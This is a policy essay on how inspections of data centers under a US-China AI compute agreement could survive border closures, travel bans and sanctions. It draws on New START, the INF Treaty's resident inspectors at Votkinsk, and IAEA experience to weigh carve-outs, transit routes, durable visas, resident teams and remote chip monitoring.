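If the United States and China made equal numbers of visits, China would learn less about American data centers than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. If every data center were the same size and China had 30, the United States would need about 216 to hold 7.2 times as much computing power. With 18 visits a year each, Chinese inspectors would have an 8 percent chance of visiting a given American site, compared with 46 percent for American inspectors at a given Chinese site. Chinese inspectors would need about 130 visits a year to match the American figure. If travel restrictions cut their visits to six, their chance would drop to about 3 percent.

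Data centers vary in size, which helps the Chinese side. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Horinger has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI puts this at only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which therefore has the equivalent of well over a million H100s. Chinese inspectors could cover a good deal of American computing power by concentrating on the largest campuses, but American developers could then hide work in smaller ones.

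Estimates of each country's share also vary. An earlier Epoch AI count of large clusters put about three-quarters of their performance in the United States and 15 percent in China in May 2025. Epoch AI's ownership figures gave Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but left out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. In all three estimates, China has far less computing power to inspect, so an American team would learn more about China from each visit than a Chinese team would about the United States.

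American negotiators would have their own reason to want more visits, because China has more hard-to-trace computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved chips equal to about 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would be missing from the suppliers' sales records for China, and their owners would have good reason not to declare them. Beijing could ask for extra visits because the United States has more computing power overall. A wartime travel restriction by either side would make it harder to carry out a deal that granted both requests.

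### What would still work after the border closed

Satellites could still monitor data centers if both governments stopped issuing visas. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the computing capacity and power supply at Horinger partly from satellite images and cooling equipment, without sending inspectors. Satellites could show new buildings going up throughout the crisis, but not whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model.

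A chip count would start to go out of date as soon as inspectors left. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow from the equivalent of 81,000 H100s to 141,000 by early 2028. If inspectors counted every chip there in November 2026 and never returned, about 43 percent of the site's capacity in early 2028 would be uncounted. Suppliers' records could fill some of the gap, but less of it as China turned to its own chips.

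Cameras would stay useful longer than a count, but they need maintenance. After Iran restricted the IAEA's access in February 2021, the agency's cameras kept recording, and Iran held the footage. The agency needed to service the equipment about every three months, and in September 2021 Iran agreed to let inspectors do so and replace the storage media. Three months is a reasonable guide for similar cameras at a data center. A camera that sent its images abroad would need new storage less often, but the host could cut the connection.

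Power sensors, data recorders and tamper-proof cases around chips have no comparable service record, because nobody has yet used them to check an international agreement. Well-made devices might run for a year or more without a visit, but that is a guess. Repairs would be a problem much sooner. One design that Scher and Thiergart describe would destroy a chip if it detected tampering with the chip's case. If inspectors could not enter, the operator would have to leave a faulty server alone or open it and risk destroying the chip and being accused of cheating.

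Functions built into new chips would suit a long closure best. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from the server. This needs no visits as long as the chip stays connected and its digital key stays secret. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer falsely in the chip's place. Inspectors would have difficulty detecting this from abroad, and a government that disconnected its chips could blame the war for the lost connection.

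Russia closed its New START sites to inspectors from August 2022 until the treaty expired in February 2026, about 42 months. Data center cameras that needed servicing every three months would miss about 14 visits during a closure that long.

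## Arrangements that could keep inspections going

New START's travel obligations applied only to the United States and Russia, and the treaty had no terms on sanctions. The negotiators of an agreement on data centers could fill both gaps, and older treaties offer models for most of the terms they would need.

### Exceptions written before a crisis

A carve-out is a written exception that lets treaty inspections continue despite sanctions, flight bans or visa limits. A government would adopt it when it ratified the inspection agreement, and any later ban would be subject to it. The exception would need to cover the aircraft and its crew, the inspectors' visas and instruments, and payments for fuel and lodging.

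Governments can write exceptions to sanctions quickly when both sides want a meeting. Two days before Trump and Putin met in Alaska on 15 August 2025, the US Treasury lifted some sanctions for the meeting, according to MIA's *US temporarily lifts some Russia sanctions ahead of Alaska meeting* (2025). The one-page *General License No. 125* (2025), from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, authorised transactions "ordinarily incident and necessary" to attending or supporting the talks. It expired just after midnight on 20 August and released no frozen Russian property.

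The licence dealt only with sanctions. Putin's aircraft also needed clearance to land and his delegation needed permission to enter, and Washington evidently granted both in time. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said afterwards that the Russians had to offer cash for fuel because they could not use the American banking system. A licence makes a payment legal, but a bank can still refuse to handle it. A treaty could avoid this problem for inspectors by requiring the host to refuel their aircraft and bill their embassy.

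Even a licence issued as quickly as the one for the Alaska meeting would come too late for surprise inspections. The Treasury issued that licence about two days before the meeting, whereas New START inspectors gave 32 hours' notice. If inspectors had needed a new exception for each trip, they would have had to request it before announcing the visit, and the host would have known when to expect them. The exception therefore has to be permanent. The UN Security Council made a similar exception in December 2022, when it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions programmes so that aid groups did not need permission case by case.

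An American exemption would have changed little in August 2022, because Russian inspectors still had visas and landing clearance. It would mainly have helped Russia pay for fuel. Russia needed exemptions from European and Canadian rules. The EU's flight ban already allowed member states to authorise a flight, but an automatic exemption for aircraft with a START call sign would have spared Russia from asking each government.

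The usual objection to exemptions is that they weaken sanctions, because one exemption encourages other groups to ask for their own and a government under sanctions could try to move goods or people on inspection flights. With a few flights a year, a list of approved passengers and an equipment check on arrival, the risk is small. The political difficulty is greater. In the spring of 2022, Finland's government would have had to explain to voters why a Russian military transport could cross the country. That would have been easier if Finnish law had required the government to allow such flights since 2011.

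### Routes that third countries promise to keep open

Third countries have previously accepted duties under an agreement between Washington and Moscow. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, and many of the American ones were based in Europe. Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed an agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors into the American bases in their countries.

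The first Soviet surprise inspection took place in West Germany. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* that a ten-person team landed at Rhein-Main air base near Frankfurt and announced that it would carry out an inspection. By June 1991, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles the treaty covered.

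These allies had a strong motive because the treaty also removed Soviet missiles aimed at them. Canada and Finland would have gained less from a Russian warhead count in Montana. But promising to let a few aircraft through would have been a small concession in 2010, when relations with Russia were better.

An agreed air route has also survived a worse crisis than the one in 2022. In 1945 the occupying powers in Germany agreed on three air corridors between Berlin and the western zones. When Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin in June 1948, the Western allies had no comparable written agreement on land access. The Soviet Union harassed flights in the corridors but did not close them, and the airlift supplied the city for more than a year. Fear of war probably restrained Moscow more than the agreement did, but the agreement made clear which flights had a right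 to use the corridors.

A transit protocol for inspections could name two routes, a short one over land and a longer one over open sea. The countries on the short route would issue standing clearance numbers, let crews leave the airport to rest without a visa, and protect the team's papers and equipment. If one of them closed its airspace, the team would switch to the sea route, and the host would have to offer a fuel stop.

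A treaty term listing a route from Kamchatka through Anchorage, with American fuel on the way, would have addressed Russia's complaint more directly than any other possible term. If New START had included one, Russia could hardly have claimed in August 2022 that its inspectors had no way to reach the United States.

A route between China and the United States is harder to protect in a crisis over Taiwan. The path over the sea starts close to the island, and the alternatives cross South Korea or Japan, which might also be involved. The two governments could agree on a handover in a neutral country such as Singapore, where the inspected country's aircraft would collect the team. The team would then depend on the government it was inspecting, as Iraq wanted UN inspectors to do in 1993. This would be easier to accept if it applied equally to both sides, and members of the Open Skies Treaty accepted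 a rule that let the observed country supply the observation aircraft.

### Visas and clearances that last through a dispute

START I required inspectors' visas to be valid for at least 24 months. A new treaty could go further by keeping visas valid until some months after the treaty ended and letting the host cancel a visa only for its holder's own conduct. It could also bar both governments from withdrawing visas or landing clearances as a countermeasure.

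Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state taking countermeasures must still respect the inviolability of the other side's diplomats and embassies. The parties to an inspection treaty could agree to give inspectors' documents the same protection.

Such a rule would not have helped Russia in August 2022, because the United States had not yet withdrawn anything, but it would have prevented the American withdrawals of June 2023. American officials would have objected that Russia could then inspect American bases while keeping its own closed.

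A weaker rule would meet that objection. A government could suspend the other side's visits as a countermeasure, but it would have to keep the visas and clearance numbers valid and continue processing changes to the inspector lists. Visits could then resume within days of a settlement instead of after several weeks of paperwork.

Negotiators could also put the travel rules in a separate agreement. In June 2023, when the United States stopped sending most New START notifications, it kept notifying Russia of missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major exercises under a 1989 one, according to the U.S. State Department. Those notices also protect the country that sends them, because they reduce the risk that a rival will mistake a test for an attack. A separate agreement on visas would offer no such benefit, so it would be more likely to fail along with the main treaty.

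### Inspectors who live at the gate

Inspectors who live near a site need an open border only when staff rotate. The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors around the clock at one missile plant in the other country for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah.

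The inspectors could patrol the fence and check what came out of the gates, but not enter the plant. This was difficult at Votkinsk because the factory still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20. Eight times a year they could also have a missile canister opened and look inside.

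The arrangement took a long time to set up. The inspected side built the housing and the inspecting side paid for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In January 1989 the US Air Force made ten cargo flights to bring in furnishings and equipment, at 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The American buildings opened that June, almost a year after the first team arrived, and the railcar scanner was still not working. The Soviet inspectors in Utah also waited more than a year for their equipment. Until it came, they checked vehicles by eye and with a tape measure, at a plant where 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week.

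Resident teams would only partly have resolved Russia's complaint in 2022. Russian inspectors already living in the United States could have stayed when the air routes closed. But a team at a factory gate cannot count the warheads on missiles in silos hundreds of kilometres away, and Russia would have needed a team at every missile and submarine base to replace the inspections it had lost.

#### Parity in Utah

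Equal access was an issue at Votkinsk too. The Soviet Union still assembled missiles there that inspectors could confuse with banned ones, while the United States had no comparable production line. The United States offered Soviet inspectors the Magna plant in Utah "for reasons of reciprocity", although the plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders regularly flew there to see for themselves.

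According to DTRA, monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year monitoring period expired. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I, but Russia no longer had monitors in the United States. In 2009, while the two governments were negotiating New START, a source close to the talks told RIA Novosti that Moscow wanted no monitoring of Votkinsk because Russian inspectors had not monitored similar American plants since 2001 (*Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S*, 2009).

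The United States pressed for an extension, but Moscow refused. The last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009, the day before START I expired, according to AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009). Instead of a resident team, New START required 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory. Russia used an argument about unequal access to end one form of inspection 13 years before it closed its nuclear sites to inspectors. Negotiators who want resident inspections to last should give each side a site that the other will still want to watch ten years later.

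#### Spying and escorts

Resident inspectors also raise fears of spying. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* took it for granted that each side would try to see what it should not. The article compared the inspectors to the small military teams that each side had kept in the other's part of Germany since the Second World War. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a member of one of these teams.

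The INF inspectors had less freedom. In Utah, American escorts took the Soviet inspectors to every event they attended outside the plant and did not allow visits to private homes, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Clubs and businesses still invited the inspectors to speak, and the inspectors were keen on sports events.

At a data center, resident inspectors could watch the gate for chips going in or out without learning anything about the models inside. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so removing 10,000 chips would mean moving 1,250 servers, or more than 160 tonnes. Inspectors with a vehicle scale would almost certainly notice. They could easily miss two servers, which would hold the 16 chips that the strictest draft treaty would allow outside monitoring.

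Staffing limits how many sites could have such a team. If the United States and China each posted 30 people at each of the other's 30 declared sites, each country would need 900 people abroad. Posting teams at only the five largest sites would take 150 people per country. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread a large training run over many data centers, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, so smaller sites would still need visits.

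Embassy staff could make some of those visits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks what foreign buyers do with defence goods before and after delivery. Embassies carry out many of the checks. An AI agreement could similarly let each government name a few trained people at its embassy as inspectors. They would already be in the country with diplomatic immunity, although governments often expel each other's diplomats in a crisis. Resident teams would need the same immunity and a guaranteed way home.

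### A neutral inspectorate

An international body could send the same inspectors to both countries, which would remove most complaints about parity. It would hire staff from countries outside the conflict and fly them on its own aircraft from a city that both sides could reach. UNSCOM worked partly this way from Bahrain, and the IAEA chartered aircraft during the pandemic.

A neutral inspectorate would have removed nearly every travel barrier that Russia cited in 2022. An aircraft from the United Arab Emirates could have flown over Finland and Canada, and the team would not have needed Russian bank cards. But neither Russia nor the United States would likely have let outsiders near its nuclear warheads, even covered ones, or relied on their count for its security.

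Governments might accept outsiders more easily in data centers, which contain commercial equipment. But many of the people who best understand large AI clusters work for American or Chinese companies. If the inspectorate hired them, both governments would doubt its neutrality, and if it did not, its teams might miss a hidden training run. Companies would also worry that staff from third countries would take their methods home. American export exceptions for inspectors do not cover such a body, so its instruments would need export licences until Washington changed the rules.

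Wasil and colleagues leave the body's powers and how countries would share influence over it to future research. Belfield's slow sequence of steps suggests that those questions could take years to negotiate. Until then, a neutral organisation could provide only the aircraft and crew to carry American and Chinese inspectors. That would solve the problem of flight bans but not of visas.

Neutral staff do not guarantee access either, as the IAEA has found in Iran.

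### Instruments that work between visits

Governments can often keep exchanging information after inspections stop. The United States and Russia made no New START inspection visits after March 2020 but exchanged data for almost three more years. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, a permanent mark that its owner applied and inspectors could read. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argued that the combination of these identifiers, data on missile movements and periodic inspections would let the United States detect any militarily significant Russian breach. But without visits, nobody could check that the marks matched the declarations.

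Remote monitoring would not have resolved Russia's complaint in 2022, because a camera cannot count warheads under a missile's nose cover. It would be more useful in a data center, where computing equipment continuously draws power and sends data that instruments can measure.

Scher and Thiergart count it as an advantage that a chip could report its location remotely without revealing it exactly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That could show that a chip was still in northern China, but not that it was still at Horinger. Inspectors or cameras would have to establish which building it was in.

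A treaty would also need rules for monitoring equipment that stops working. It could require the host to keep the power and data links running and to store a copy of all readings on site. If the readings stopped for more than three days, the other side could send someone to check, starting with embassy staff if the border was closed. A government could still cut the link and call it an accident, but that would be harder to excuse a second time.

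Instruments at declared sites do not help find secret ones. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could hide an illegal data center underground, or put it in a power plant to disguise its electricity use. The search for those sites would depend on satellites and intelligence agencies whether or not the border was open.

### Exemptions with a deadline

The New START exemption clause did not limit how many sites a government could close to inspectors or for how long, and Russia used it in 2022 to close all of its sites. A new clause could let a government exempt at most three of 30 declared sites at a time, for up to 30 days, and only because of a condition at the site itself. The government could extend an exemption only if a joint commission agreed.

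The INF Treaty made its resident teams' monitoring rights depend on something inspectors could observe. After the second year, if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one, both sides would lose those rights, and they would regain them if assembly resumed.

The treaty should also provide for failed trips. Under the INF Treaty, a visit cancelled because of events outside the parties' control did not count against the annual quota. An AI agreement could add that the host must accept a replacement visit by a fixed date and help arrange the route. In the hypothetical agreement with 18 visits a year to 30 sites, losing six visits without replacing them would cut the chance of inspecting a given site in a year from 46 to 33 percent.

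The deadline would have to be much shorter than for missiles, because a two-month delay would cover half of a four-month training run. Two weeks would be more suitable, and the operator should have to keep its computing records for the missed period.

In 2022 such a rule would have tested Russia's claim. To get a replacement visit, Russia would first have had to announce an inspection and submit a flight plan. If closed airspace had then stopped the flight, the United States would have owed Russia another date and a workable route, which would have been a better remedy for Russia than closing its own sites.

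### When a government has decided to stop

None of these terms can force a government to admit inspectors. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw, and by 2023 Russia was making demands over Ukraine that no clause about flights could have met.

Good travel terms can still remove a pretext for refusing inspections. If New START had listed open routes and limited the exemption clause, Moscow would have had to choose in August 2022 between admitting the American team and giving the political reasons it did not give until late November. The United States would have learned more than three months earlier what the dispute was really about, and might have spent less of that time discussing travel. The gain would have been modest and probably would not have saved the treaty.

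Resident inspectors also make a refusal visible, as in a dispute at Votkinsk in March 1990. The Soviet side had not yet agreed that CargoScan, the American railcar scanner, was ready for use, so it would not let a railcar carrying a missile be scanned. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant observation, while senior officials discussed the problem. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials said they were removing it immediately and that more railcars would follow without a scan.

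The Americans saw the missile leave, so nobody could dispute what had happened. Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter personally, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint about the treaty up to then. The newspaper reported that the administration feared critics would use the episode against new arms treaties it hoped to sign that year. The two governments settled the dispute later that month. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* called the missile's departure a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

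Moscow had good reason to settle in 1990 because it wanted those treaties too. In 2022 it had less to lose. Iran has kept inspectors out despite repeated resolutions from the IAEA's board. Making a refusal visible works best against a government that still wants something from the other side. The United States and China may still want something from each other in the chip trade, at least until China can make enough chips of its own.

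### Which terms suit data centers

The easiest terms to arrange are permanent carve-outs, a transit protocol, long-lasting visas, a limited exemption clause and a right to replacement visits, which need only legal drafting. They suit data centers as well as missile bases, and they should be in place before a crisis. The United States would also need a law that lets inspectors enter private data centers, because a company's court challenge could hold up a visit even when inspectors are free to fly in.

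Resident inspectors suit the largest sites because computing power is concentrated there, trucks are easy to check, and a team at the gate could service the cameras every three months even if no flights arrived. China should probably have teams at more American sites than the United States has at Chinese ones, because far more of the world's AI chips are in the United States. American negotiators would resist, but an equal number of teams could leave China with a grievance like the one Russia raised about Votkinsk in 2009.

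Remote instruments will matter more as they improve, but most still need development, and a neutral inspectorate is probably even further off. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend at first on visiting inspectors, who are the most vulnerable to closed borders. The American team at Votkinsk waited almost a year for its buildings and longer for a working scanner, although the INF Treaty's ban on production applied from the first day. An AI agreement could instead bring its travel terms and first resident teams into effect a year or two before its limits on computing.
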